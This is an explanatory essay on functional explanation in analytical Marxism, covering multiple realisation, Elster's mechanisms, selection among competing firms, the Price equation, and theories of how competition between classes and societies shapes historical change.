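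Many different arrangements of individuals can amount to the same social type, which philosophers call multiple realisation. There may therefore be no single type of individual behaviour that could replace the social type in an explanation. Fitness in biology is similar, since a giraffe may owe its fitness to its neck and a frog to its tongue. Water is different, because every sample of it consists of H2O, so chemists can replace one description with the other. Levine, Sober and Wright thought it was an empirical question whether social types could be replaced in this way, and that nobody had given a good reason to expect that they could. They did not claim to have proved it impossible.

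Nichter suggested that an individualist could answer that "profitable" might be equivalent to a very long list of conditions joined by "or", such as "has a careful foreman, or buys cheap coal, or sells fashionable cloth". The length of the list would explain why profitability can take so many forms. Nichter himself was confident that no such list existed. Wright replied that he couldn't see what it would mean to replace one simple claim with a virtually infinite number of them.

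Another problem with the list is that whoever writes it has to use the idea of profit it is supposed to replace. Before anyone sold cloth by telegraph, "takes orders by telegraph" was not on the list, and the only way to know that it should be added is to see that it makes money.

The individualist can answer better by defining profit in terms of what people pay one another. A mill is profitable if its customers pay the owner more than he pays his workers and suppliers. It survives because people keep working for an owner who pays them and stop when he can't. This explanation describes a type and holds for all three mills, but it mentions only individuals and their relations. Multiple realisation affects how profit keeps a mill open much less than it affects how the mill comes to make a profit.

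Even this answer works better for a mill with one owner than for firms in general. A bank may keep a company going through ten years of losses, or a government may rescue it. In a large corporation, it is hard to say who "the owner" is without mentioning shares and company law. The individualist can try to analyse those too, but has to do it separately for each kind of firm. Levine, Sober and Wright are probably right that the general explanation cannot be replaced in practice, although their argument doesn't show that it never could be.

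Sober himself later criticised the use of multiple realisation against reductionism by considering what a complete physics could explain in principle. The philosopher Lauren Ross answers that his analysis concerns the explanation of tokens (particular events), whereas the argument is strongest when it concerns types (kinds of event). For example, a complete account of everyone who worked in the three mills would explain why each mill survived, but a reader could finish it without learning that profitable firms tend to last.

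Marxists still have to look at individuals. Even Levine, Sober and Wright thought that a social theory needed an account of what individuals do to be credible. Wright adds that such an account can help to resolve anomalies, because it may show why a general pattern fails in some places. The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood, in *Rational Choice Marxism*, remarks that their article deflates the claims of individualism "practically to the vanishing point". But this does not weaken Elster's argument about the reserve army, which depends on what each mill owner has reason to do, not on whether "unemployment" can be defined in terms of individuals.

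### Mechanisms that explain but do not predict

Elster's later work gave a more modest account of mechanisms. Persson (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation in social contexts*, quotes his 2007 definition of mechanisms as "frequently occurring and easily recognizable causal patterns" that start under conditions we generally don't know, or have consequences we can't determine. They let us explain events but not predict them. Elster still regarded laws as the ideal, but thought social scientists had hardly any.

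Elster's main example is the children of alcoholics. Some drink heavily because they grew up with a parent who did, and others avoid alcohol for the same reason. Nobody can predict which will happen to a particular child, but once the child has grown up, we can recognise which of these two familiar patterns they followed.

In this example, we do not know which of two processes will start. In other cases, both start and we do not know which will be stronger. For example, training makes people better swimmers, which reduces their risk of drowning, but it also makes them more confident, which leads them to swim further out. The training may make drowning more or less likely, depending on the swimmer.

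This is a weaker standard than a consequence law, which would have to specify when the effect occurs. It also risks letting the theorist explain any outcome, a danger Elster had noticed in Marxist theories of the state. If the son of an alcoholic drinks, the theorist can say he is copying his father, and if he doesn't, that he is reacting against him. To avoid this, the theorist needs evidence from the family itself. The son may have begun by finishing his father's bottles at fourteen, or he may have started drinking only when he joined the navy, in which case his father may have had nothing to do with it.

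Persson raises a different problem, which is that on Elster's account, learning more about a case can leave us less able to explain it. Suppose a social worker finds that in her town, the children of alcoholics avoid drink if they have a close relative who doesn't drink, and otherwise become drinkers. She now knows which process will start, so by Elster's definition she no longer has a mechanism. Elster said that in such cases a law replaces it. But her finding may not hold in the next town, and then she doesn't have a law either.

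Persson gives a real case from economics, a model that attributes inflation to growth in the money supply. The model fitted prices in Sri Lanka well but failed badly in South Korea. An economist could have used it to explain Sri Lankan prices without believing it was a law for every country.

The simplest remedy is to remove the reference to our ignorance from the definition and define a mechanism as the process by which a cause produces its effect, whether or not anyone knows when it will operate. The social worker would keep her explanation and could even make predictions about the next family in her town, but she would need more research before saying anything about a family elsewhere.

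## Competition between firms as a selecting mechanism

Cohen and Elster agreed that competition could turn a benefit into a cause without anyone planning it, because profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones close. Cohen's Darwinian version of the shoe trade example depends on this process, and Elster conceded that it could support a functional explanation.

Economists developed the idea to solve a problem with their models, which assumed that firms maximise profit. Real owners seldom know what would earn them the most, and many just add a customary markup to their costs. But if owners with unprofitable habits go out of business, the models might still describe those who remain.

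### Alchian: survival without foresight

Alchian (1950) began *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* by arguing that nobody who faces an uncertain future can follow the advice to maximise profit. Suppose a mill owner can weave plain sheets, which will earn between £90 and £110 this year, or striped cloth, which may earn £300 or lose £50. He may prefer one gamble to the other, but he can't know which cloth will earn more, so telling him to pick the more profitable one doesn't help.

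Alchian therefore looked at results instead of motives. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, and it can earn one by being better than its actual competitors, however poor they are. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

He imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago, each on a road picked at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving. Someone who knew where the stations were could have predicted this without knowing anything about the drivers. If the petrol then moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no driver has changed course.

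His economic example is a rise in wages. Suppose every mill owner truthfully tells an interviewer that he has kept the same number of workers. Mills that already used few workers per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive. The rise in wages therefore reduces the average number of workers per machine.

By the same reasoning, a firm's long life is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players' wins are equal again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would remain after a thousand years. To judge a firm that has lasted a century, one would have to know how many others started and what risks they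 ran.

Alchian left out foresight at first to see how much competition could do without it, although he did not think that owners really behave at random. He then added that owners experiment and copy firms that seem successful. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. An owner can also innovate by accident if he copies a rival imperfectly and the difference turns out to be profitable.

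### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's question

Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953. He wrote that owners might decide what to do by "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but that those who happened to act like well-informed profit maximisers would prosper and expand, while the rest would lose resources. He argued that economists could therefore keep assuming that firms behave as if they maximised profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), which introduces a journal issue on the subject, points out that this goes well beyond Alchian, who expected competition to produce only relatively good results.

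Suppose that some mills in a district make a length of cloth for nine shillings and others for ten, and that a mill nobody has thought of building could make it for six. Alchian's argument predicts that the nine-shilling mills will take over, but Friedman's conclusion requires someone to build the six-shilling mill. Another economist, Stephen Enke, tried in 1951 to defend something like Friedman's conclusion by arguing that where competition is active, only firms that have almost or completely found the best arrangement will survive in the long run. But Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of later work, that selection can act only on behaviour that some firm already displays.

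Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked under what conditions competition would have the result Friedman claimed. He and Richard Nelson later developed a theory of the process itself. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter 1982) describes a firm as having certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time, and as searching for better ones. They used computer simulations to work out how an industry of such firms would develop. In the most complex simulations, profitable firms buy more machinery while unprofitable firms shrink and look for cheaper methods, so the industry improves both because good firms grow and because bad ones change. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), who build on the book, treat a firm's routines as the trait that persists and the firm as what competition selects.

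Nelson and Winter also constructed a case in which Friedman would be right. As Blume and Easley describe it, prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms pay for new machines out of past profits. Firms that maximise profit have the most to reinvest, so they grow fastest and eventually dominate the industry. In actual markets, however, prices change when firms grow, and firms also borrow.

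In *Explaining Technical Change*, Elster treated the argument from competition as a functional explanation of the right form. A profitable rule of thumb for replacing spindles can satisfy all five of his conditions for such an explanation if mill owners follow it from habit, never notice how it benefits them, and use the profit to expand or to buy mills that don't follow it. He was much less willing to accept that real markets keep firms close to maximum profit, especially when circumstances change quickly.

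### What selection requires

For a practice to spread by selection, firms have to differ in whether they use it, and a firm that uses it this year has to be likely to use it next year. The practice also has to cause some of the difference in whether firms survive or how much they grow, and conditions have to stay the same long enough for that difference to add up.

Imitation can remove the differences between firms that competition selects among. If every mill owner in a county learns from the same manual to charge a fifth more than his costs, a slump may close half the mills without changing the usual markup. Alchian noticed that copying also protects an owner from blame, since people forgive a loss more readily when he followed the usual rule than when he broke it. Owners may therefore avoid experiments that could have produced a better rule for competition to select.

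Competition can select among habits that owners picked by what Friedman calls "random chance", but only if the owners then keep those habits, as the drivers kept to their roads. If the drivers had picked a new road at every junction, those who found petrol on Monday would have been no more likely than anyone else to find it on Tuesday. Similarly, a mill may expand for ten years because its foreman wastes very little cotton. If he retires and nobody else knows how he did it, the trade is left with a large mill that has ordinary costs.

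Even a lasting trait may spread for reasons unrelated to its effects. Suppose the mill with the best machines also has a strict rule against talking, and young managers who train there introduce both in their next jobs. The rule will spread, but only because it accompanies good machines. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* uses a term from biology, saying that such traits "hitchhike" on useful ones and can become common even when they are harmful.

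The pursuit of profit can also shorten a firm's life. Blume and Easley report a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners decide each year how much of the earnings to take out and how much to leave in the firm. Owners who maximise the expected value of their payments, counting later money for less, will leave only a limited reserve. Suppose the reserve never exceeds £300, a bad year costs £100, and each year has a one in four chance of being bad. Four bad years in a row will eventually occur and bankrupt the firm. An owner who left more money in the firm would earn less by this measure, but the firm would be more likely to last.

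Investors could keep badly managed firms out if they always recognised them, but some investors make mistakes, and they will not necessarily lose their money and influence as a result. Blume and Easley explain how such investors can persist where people cannot trade freely against every possible future event. If optimists push up the price of an asset, more sensible people may reasonably decide to spend now instead of saving. The optimists keep saving and end up with more of the wealth.

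Selection is slow when the more efficient firms have only a small advantage. If efficient mills employ a tenth of the workers in a trade and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the others grow by 3 per cent, the efficient mills will take nearly 230 years to employ nine-tenths of the workers. Mill technology will probably have changed before then. If the efficient mills instead grew by 10 per cent a year and the others shrank by 10 per cent, it would take about 22 years. An argument from selection should therefore include some estimate of how much faster the better firms grow.

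Selection can also change the conditions under which firms compete. Suppose steam mills are more profitable than water mills while steam mills are few. As steam mills multiply, they bid up the price of coal until water mills are more profitable. Nelson and Winter recognised that the ranking of decision rules might change with the market in this way. In a 2002 paper that their survey summarises, Blume and Easley analysed an economy in which prices respond to what firms do. In their model, only profit maximisers persist if the economy reaches a steady state, but it may never reach one, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the meantime.

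### The Price equation

An industry's average can improve because better firms grow or because existing firms change. George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two:

> Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Let z be the number of pairs of shoes each worker in a firm makes per day. Then z̄ is the average over all workers in the trade, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. A firm's growth, w, is its number of workers at the end divided by its number at the start, so a firm that halves has a w of 0.5 and one that closes has a w of 0. The average growth is w̄.

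The first term measures selection between firms. Cov, the covariance, is positive when firms with a higher z grow more than average, negative when they grow less, and zero when there is neither tendency. The second term measures change within firms. Δz is the change in a firm's own output per worker, and E is the average over firms. The equation multiplies each change by w because an improvement in a firm that has grown affects more workers. It divides both terms by w̄ so that only relative growth counts, which means selection would have no effect if every firm in the trade doubled.

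Three shoe firms, A, B and C, start with a hundred workers each. In the first version, A loses half its workers and C gains fifty, but no firm changes its methods. In the second, A copies B's methods and all three firms keep their workers.

| Firm | At the start | Selection only | Change within firms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 workers, 3 pairs each | 50 workers, 3 pairs each | 100 workers, 6 pairs each |
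| B | 100 workers, 6 pairs each | 100 workers, 6 pairs each | 100 workers, 6 pairs each |
| C | 100 workers, 9 pairs each | 150 workers, 9 pairs each | 100 workers, 9 pairs each |
| Average per worker | 6 pairs | 7 pairs | 7 pairs |

To find the covariance in the first version, we multiply the difference between each firm's growth and the average of 1 by the difference between its output and the average of 6, then average the results. For A the product is −0.5 × −3, or 1.5. For B it is zero, and for C it is 0.5 × 3, also 1.5. The average of the three is 1. The second term is zero because no firm changed its methods, so selection accounts for the whole gain of one pair.

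In the second version, every firm has a growth of 1, so the covariance is zero. A's output rises by three pairs and the others' by none, an average rise of one pair, so the second term accounts for the whole increase. Someone who knew only that the average had risen from six pairs to seven could not tell which version had happened.

The two terms can also cancel. Suppose the workers move as in the first version, but every firm gets careless and makes one fewer pair per worker. The average stays at six because selection adds one pair per worker and carelessness removes one. A steady average is therefore no evidence that selection is weak.

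The equation holds for any set of figures, so it cannot show by itself that high output made a firm grow. C may have taken on fifty workers because the owner's cousin gave it an army contract. The first term would still be 1, even if the cousin would have given C the contract when it made only three pairs. As with the Welsh choirs, a historian would have to look for cases that separate the two possible causes, such as productive firms whose owners had no such connections.

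The result also depends on what one counts as a unit, even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose C buys A, keeps all of A's workers, and teaches them to make nine pairs, which raises the average from six to eight. If the units are firms, the gain came entirely from selection, because A disappeared and C doubled in size. But the gain came entirely from change within units if one counts workshops, since all three survived at the same size and one of them improved.

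### How strong selection is

Economists often split an industry's productivity growth in a similar way, into improvement within firms, movement of workers or sales to more productive firms, and the entry and closure of firms. The share attributed to each depends partly on how economists calculate the split.

Suppose that A closes and a new firm, D, opens with a hundred workers who make six pairs each, while B and C carry on as before. The average again rises from six to seven. If one compares A and D with the firms that stayed open, whose average is 7.5, A's closure added one and a half pairs to the overall average and D's arrival took away half a pair. If one compares them with the original average of six, the closure added one pair and the arrival added nothing. By either method D seems to have made no positive contribution, although it makes twice as many pairs per worker as A did. Percentages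 from two such studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same method.

Persistent differences between firms are also evidence about the strength of selection. If competition quickly removed all but the best, firms in the same trade should be much alike. Winter writes in *Muddles and Models of Management* that a rapidly growing body of statistical research has underscored how puzzling the actual differences are. These differences don't prove that selection is weak, since new owners might keep opening weak firms even if each one closed within a year. Evidence that the same weak firms stayed open for a long time would be stronger.

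Some research on organisations suggests that large ones can survive despite being weak competitors. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by William Barnett on large organisations, whose size gives them institutional advantages that protect them from failure. Small organisations lack this protection, so those that survive are likely to be strong competitors. Barnett predicted that large survivors would put less competitive pressure on others, and his data supported this. An industry full of old, large firms may therefore have gone through a great deal of selection without ending up with the most capable firms.

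Selection may also be slow. Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison simulated competition between organisations. Their simulated populations took a very long time to stabilise, and in many cases a stronger strategy never displaced a weaker one that had become established early. These results come from models, though the models used values based on a large body of earlier research on real organisations.

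Selection is even less reliable when luck lasts. Jerker Denrell and his colleagues modelled firms whose results depend on skill and chance, where luck tends to carry over from one year to the next and extreme luck is fairly common. Over time, luck accounts for more of the very good results, and selection can end up working against the most skilled firms. Whether this happens in a given trade depends on how much luck varies and how long it persists. The model would be a poor guide to a trade where takings depend mostly on what the owner does, such as how early he opens his shop.

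Competition can also improve firms without closing any. Barnett found that organisations exposed to competition performed better, and he attributed this to a cycle of learning. Rivalry makes a firm learn, and the firm then becomes a tougher rival, which forces the others to learn too. The Price equation counts this improvement within firms in its second term, so a small first term doesn't mean that competition has had little effect. But firms that have learned to do well under one set of conditions may do especially badly when conditions change.

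Many studies of such learning count how often an organisation has failed and find that its performance improves as the count rises. In the same journal issue, however, Bennett and Snyder show that this method can produce apparent learning where there is none. A count of past failures can only go up, so it can easily seem to explain something else that changes over time. Stronger evidence would show what the firm did differently after a failure and whether that change improved its performance.

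This research suggests that a firm can be mediocre for a long time if its rivals are no better, or if it is large or lucky. Alchian said more or less the same, so his argument is still useful. The research is much harder to reconcile with Friedman's view that economists can usually ignore how firms make decisions.

### Profitable for whom

Where selection does work well, it favours the better practices among those that firms have tried, and these may be only local optima. "Better" here means more profitable for the firm, because a firm survives on its own profits, whatever its methods do to other people.

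Suppose ten dye works share a river, and each would earn £15 a year if waste were not a problem. A works pays £10 to clean its waste. Each works that dumps its waste instead costs all ten works £2 each, including itself, because they all need clean water. If all ten clean their waste, each earns £5.

One works starts dumping. It now earns £13 a year and the others earn £3, so it has far more money to expand or to buy up a neighbour. Once three are dumping, those that still clean their waste lose £1 a year and begin to close. The owners who take over their buildings can stay in business only if they dump too. When eight works are dumping, the river is so dirty that even the works that dump lose £1 a year.

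At every stage, a works that dumped earned £10 more than one that didn't. Dumping therefore spread because it was profitable for each firm that did it, not because it benefited the dye trade, which it ruined, or the town downstream. This limits how far Marxists can use the argument, since their explanations usually refer to what benefits capitalists as a class. The owners of the dye works would all gain from a law against dumping, but competition between them will not produce one. That would happen only if the owners acted together, or if towns with such laws outlasted towns without them.

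## Class choice and competition between societies as mechanisms of history

Competition between firms cannot explain how capitalism began, because it works only where producers already have to sell at a profit. A feudal lord who ran his estate badly was poorer than his neighbours, but he kept his land and serfs, and nobody could put him out of business by underselling him. If relations of production exist because they help the productive forces grow, as the primacy thesis requires, some mechanism other than the market has to connect the two.

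### Backing the more productive class

G. A. Cohen suggested that people side with the class that can do most for production. As Van Parijs summarises it, the class with most to gain from new relations of production attracts allies, because nearly everyone has some interest in greater productive capacity, and together they overthrow the ruling class. For example, if farmers could drain marshes that landlords leave wet, craftsmen who want cheaper bread might back the farmers against the landlords. Cohen thought it secondary whether the struggle took ten years or a hundred, because such details would not change who won in the end.

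Chibber (2011), in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory*, discusses a later version in which the allies need no common plan. Each person prefers relations of production that would let him work less, and these separate preferences together change the relations. Chibber can imagine people choosing in this way but doubts that they ever get the chance. A thirteenth-century ploughman, for example, may never have heard of a labour market, and would have no access to one even if he had. Any relations that are established also give some people power, and those people will defend them even after more productive relations become available.

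Joshua Cohen, who had cited the fall of Rome against the development thesis, also disputed an earlier step in the argument, the claim that scarcity, intelligence and rationality are enough to make production grow. In a 1982 review, he argued that people who want to be better off do not necessarily have an interest in productive growth, since they can also get richer at one another's expense.

Suppose two neighbouring lords can each afford either drains or soldiers. If both drain their marshes, each gains £10 a year. If only one does, the other uses his soldiers to seize the improved land and gains £12, while the lord who drained loses £5. If both hire soldiers, neither gains anything. Each lord does better by hiring soldiers whatever the other does, so neither drains his marshes, even though both are intelligent, rational and short of land.

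G. A. Cohen and the philosopher Will Kymlicka replied that people who deal with each other repeatedly may learn to co-operate, as the mill workers did when they expected to work together for years. In *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, Joshua Cohen concedes that he overstated his criticism and that our surroundings might force us into such dealings. But growth would then depend on this further fact about our surroundings, and he remains unconvinced that any such fact has ruled out societies that obstruct growth.

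Even people who all want the same change may be unable to carry it out. Van Parijs points out that a transition from one kind of society to another is very unlike a vote, and an overwhelming majority can lose. Marxists usually answer that technology also strengthens the class that will benefit from the change, since large factories bring workers together and make them easier to organise. Levine and Wright replied in 1980 that advanced capitalism also divides workers into separate labour markets, so it is far from obvious that workers become stronger overall.

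Brenner's comparison of European regions after the Black Death, which arrived in 1347, suggests how much the relative strength of lords and peasants matters. In Chibber's summary, French peasants kept their hold on the land, while lords east of the river Elbe forced their peasants into a new serfdom. English lords were too weak to impose serfdom but strong enough to stop peasants from gaining secure ownership, and English farming became capitalist. These regions had broadly similar ploughs and had suffered the same plague. If people generally backed the most productive arrangement, the results should have been more alike.

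### Crises and the search for new relations

Van Parijs tried to supply a mechanism that does not require anyone to know the best arrangement in advance. He applied reinforcement, the process by which his quarrelsome villagers would settle on a choir, to a whole society. In the simplest version, people try various relations of production, notice which ones make production grow fastest, and keep those.

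He saw that this version would need too many trials. One mill can test a shorter working day, but trying capitalism on a single farm would not show what it does to a country. Societies that rarely change their relations of production have almost no chance of finding the best ones, and frequent changes would leave no settled match between relations and technology to explain.

His solution was to suppose that societies, like the villagers, search only when things are bad enough. The feedback loop then has four steps:

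1. The productive forces outgrow the existing relations, which begin to cause crises such as overproduction and mass unemployment.
2. The crises lead people to try other relations, more or less blindly.
3. Relations that also cause severe crises soon give way in turn.
4. When people hit on relations that keep crises bearable, they stop searching, and those relations last.

This loop can make a crisis-ridden form of relations rare, but it cannot select the more productive of two equally stable forms. In an invented example, a society has three possible forms and, whenever it abandons one, moves to either of the others with equal probability. Each generation it has a one in two chance of abandoning the first form, which is full of crises, and a one in a hundred chance of abandoning either of the others. In the very long run it will spend about 1 per cent of its time under the first form and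 divide the rest equally between the other two, even if one of them produces twice as much as the other.

Van Parijs therefore gave up the claim that the best relations prevail and kept the claim that very bad ones do not last. He also replaced growth with the avoidance of crises as the criterion. It is hard to believe that capitalism will stop developing technology altogether, and people are unlikely to revolt just because another system would develop it faster, whereas unemployment is a much more obvious reason to revolt.

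The loop still works only if a crisis gives everyone roughly the same reason to want a change. Van Parijs thinks this assumption is acceptable for smaller reforms, such as a shorter working day, which could benefit the mill owners too in the long run, although none of them wanted to be the first to adopt it. But a ruling class whose system disappears loses permanently, so it has strong reason to resist, and the outcome depends on who is stronger.

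To close this gap, Van Parijs considers a suggestion from Cohen and Roemer that people's sense of injustice changes with the system's performance, so that as crises get worse, the exploited become angrier and the exploiters lose confidence in their right to use force. This requires a standard of justice by which a failing system looks worse than a successful one. The traditional Marxist definition of exploitation doesn't provide one, because workers lack control over part of what they produce in good times as well as bad. Van Parijs prefers the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, adapted so that a system is legitimate only if its worst-off members do better than the worst-off would under any alternative. A system that falls into repeated crises is likely to fail this test.

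This supplies the missing link, but a weak one. People would have to judge, at least roughly, how the poorest would live under a system that may not exist anywhere. They may also respond to hardship by coming to accept it, as Veyne thought the poor of antiquity did. The causes may also run the other way. Van Parijs notes that workers who think their wages unjust may resist wage cuts more fiercely, which squeezes profits and so brings on the crisis that was supposed to explain their anger. He admits that his conditions are worryingly strict, and recommends that Marxists put more of their effort into approaches such as game theory.

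### Competition between societies

A ruling class that blocks every reform at home may still face threats from other societies. Marxists knew that technologies and institutions spread between countries, but they had usually described transitions as developing within a society. Christopher Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* (1990) took up the neglected role of competition between societies. Bertram and the sociologist Alan Carling developed the view that more productive societies defeat or absorb less productive ones, or the less productive ones copy them.

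In *Analytical Marxism and Historical Materialism* (1993), Carling compares the theory to Darwinism, which explains how species originate by genetics and what happens to them afterwards by selection. In his version of Marxism, class struggle produces new relations of production, and competition determines their later history. This lets him accept Brenner's account of how capitalism began without giving up the primacy of the productive forces.

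To explain the origin of capitalism, Carling treats the English, French and Polish outcomes as three variants of feudalism. Medieval Europe had no central government to make them uniform, and its population repeatedly grew and collapsed. Each collapse weakened the existing owners and reopened the struggle over land. Carling argues that as long as some region had the English variant, one of these struggles would eventually lead to capitalism. But if a collapse came every three centuries and had a one in ten chance of producing capitalism, the average wait would be three thousand years.

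Once capitalism exists somewhere, its spread is easier to explain. A country that produces far more than its neighbours can undersell them, invest in them or afford a larger army. Chibber accepts that this may explain how capitalism displaced feudalism, but objects that the productivity gap between the two was unprecedented. Earlier kinds of society differed much less in productivity, so the link between productivity and victory was weaker.

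Carling's selection mechanism requires that a society's relations of production help determine whether it survives. But victory in war depends on the size of the army as well as the efficiency of the economy that pays for it. An empire that raises £1 a year from each of its ten million subjects has £10 million to spend on soldiers, while a republic that can spare £5 from each of its one million citizens has only £5 million. Carling admitted that a large, backward empire could defeat a small, advanced rival. The Mongols, most of them herders, conquered China in the thirteenth century, when it was probably the most productive country in the world.

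The winning society also has to pass on its relations of production. Carling (2002), in *Analytical Marxism and the debate on social evolution*, notes that, in biology, a population adapts by natural selection if its members multiply, vary and inherit their traits. Societies vary a great deal, but they seldom multiply, and the new societies they produce may not resemble them. In the seventeenth century, for example, England had colonies of family farms in Massachusetts and of slave plantations in Jamaica. Conquest is no more reliable a way to pass on relations of production. The Mongols did not turn China into pasture, and Chibber doubts that many pre-capitalist conquerors had the power to rebuild the economies they conquered, even if they wanted to.

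There are also far fewer societies than firms. If eight states fight a knockout tournament, and the more productive side wins each war 60 per cent of the time, the most productive state will win all three of its wars only about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if each war were decided by chance. Among thousands of states such an advantage would show up clearly in the average, but a single continent's history could easily go the other way. Carling seems about right to conclude that competition gives history a bias "weaker than a tendency but considerably stronger than nothing at all".

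Societies can also adapt by copying their rivals, so none of them has to disappear. Chibber is sceptical of this too, because rulers who copied a more productive economy would have to dismantle the relations that keep them in power. But they may be able to change those relations and keep much of their power. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its government abolished serfdom, hoping to build a stronger state, and the landlords took a good deal of the peasants' land as compensation. Prussia survived with different relations of production, which is a change within a unit and belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

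*Technological Change and the International System* offers more systematic evidence that rivalry makes countries adapt. It examines how quickly countries took up twenty important technologies between 1820 and 2009, using more than 90,000 observations. Countries adopted technology faster when the international system was less concentrated, and so more competitive. Changes in concentration also came before changes in adoption. The proposed explanation is that leaders promote new technology because they fear attack or coercion. This is good evidence that competition pushes countries to adopt technology, but it doesn't show that competition changes property relations, since a country can buy railways and telegraphs without changing who owns its land.

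Spruyt (1994) argues in *Institutional selection in international relations* that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over other ways of organising political life in Europe. They could standardise such things as weights and measures across their territory, and this more rational economy went with a greater capacity to wage war. In this case economic and military strength favoured the same institution, as Carling's mechanism requires. But that institution is compatible with different class structures, since a state with uniform weights and measures could still have serfs or wage workers.

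### Competition as a limit

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more general mechanism called military–economic adaptationism. He wanted to preserve what was sensible in technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Historians who study one invention closely usually find people arguing over it and making choices. Dafoe thought these historians could be right about their cases even though, over larger populations and longer periods, economic and military competition limits which technologies and institutions last.

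In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe agreed with critics of determinism that a technology only opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

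Japan, for example, could neglect available weapons technology only while it was isolated. Its rulers restricted the making of guns in the seventeenth century and faced little foreign pressure to reverse the policy for about two hundred years. When American warships arrived in 1853, the government and the regional lords hurried to acquire modern weapons.

Dafoe's mechanism covers both elimination and adaptation, so Prussia's reform supports it just as a Prussian collapse would have. Supporting it therefore requires evidence that the pressure came from rivals and not from some change at home. The mechanism also explains what competition rules out better than what a society will choose. Several ways of organising a country might all support a good enough army, and competition would then not favour the one with the freest peasants or the shortest working day.

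### Optimality, compatibility and superiority

None of these mechanisms is precise enough to pick out the best relations of production every time. Yet Cohen's theory seemed to need an optimality claim, that the relations that prevail are the best available for further growth. Wright and Levine had argued in 1980 that if the productive forces only rule out relations that hold them back, the forces cannot explain why a society has one of the remaining kinds and not another.

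Wright, Levine and Sober later defended a weaker theory without that claim. As Chibber reports it, the theory requires only compatibility, meaning that new relations will normally let the productive forces keep developing, or at least preserve the level already reached, and that losses will be rare. Superiority, the claim that relations which develop production better tend to prevail, is stronger than compatibility but weaker than optimality. The differences are easiest to see in an example, with invented growth rates, of a country where feudal relations have stopped production from growing.

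| Possible successor | Growth per century | Optimality | Compatibility | Superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage labour | 20% | Certain | Possible | Most likely |
| Peasant co-operatives | 12% | Excluded | Possible | Less likely |
| State farms | 3% | Excluded | Possible | Less likely still |
| Slave estates | −10% | Excluded | Unlikely | Least likely |

If the country ends up with state farms, the optimality claim is false, but the weaker claims are consistent with either state farms or co-operatives.

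Wright, Levine and Sober thought that history would still have a direction. Few people gain from a lasting fall in productivity, and some people will always want to work less for the same result. So a society is less likely to slip back than either to stay where it is or to move forward. Suppose that in any century it has a 10 per cent chance of moving up a level, a 2 per cent chance of falling one, and an 88 per cent chance of staying put. Over fifty centuries it will rise by about four levels on average, but any given five centuries are slightly more likely than not to pass without change.

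Chibber thinks that even this modest tendency for productive power to grow lacks support. A peasant who raises his yield may only end up paying more rent. A lord may prefer a poorer estate to a richer one whose peasants are harder to supervise. New methods can also fail, and one bad harvest can starve a peasant family. In his view, the only claim left is that societies tend not to adopt relations that would destroy the productive power they already have.

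Wright suggested giving the productive forces a larger explanatory role by saying that their growth at least puts better relations of production on the agenda. He and his co-authors had explained the welfare state similarly. Strong labour movements made some kind of welfare state likely, while wars, elections and civil servants determined when it came and what form it took. Chibber replies that this works for the welfare state because workers want one and use their growing strength to get it. A larger surplus does not necessarily strengthen people who want new relations of production. It may go to people who want to keep the existing ones, and pay for their soldiers.

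Chibber adds that the claim against regression is hardly distinctive of Marxism, since non-Marxist historians of society such as Ernest Gellner and Michael Mann also hold that large losses of technical knowledge are rare. A historian who asks why England became capitalist wants to know why it did not become a country of independent peasants, like much of France. An explanation that rules out only a large technical regression doesn't answer that question, and Chibber thinks class struggle will usually provide the answer.

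### What the weaker theory leaves unexplained

Joshua Cohen similarly criticizes G. A. Cohen's later revisions as indeterminate. He focuses on a minimal version of the restricted theory, in which economic changes must have a technological explanation only when they affect the growth of the productive forces, and everything else may have any cause.

The decline of Roman slavery shows how much the minimal theory leaves out. G. A. Cohen had conceded that there was no plausible case that a given level of technology required serfdom rather than slavery. Joshua Cohen agrees, and infers that the minimal theory would hold equally well if Christianity, Stoic philosophy or a struggle for power had caused the change from one to the other. Yet it mattered a great deal to the people concerned whether they were slaves or serfs. Marx's theory was supposed to explain changes in freedom and exploitation,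 and to give some grounds for expecting less misery in future.

Even where production is at stake, the theory may not specify what counts as doing better. G. A. Cohen had suggested that relations of production hold back the productive forces when other relations would give a higher standard of living, in some broad sense. But two systems of ten people could be ranked differently depending on the measure used. If the first gives nine people £10 each and the tenth £100, and the second gives everyone £15, the first has the higher total, £190 against £150, but its poorest members are worse off. Until someone specifies which measure matters, the theory's defenders could count either outcome as a success, much as Elster's careless Marxists could by changing the time horizon.

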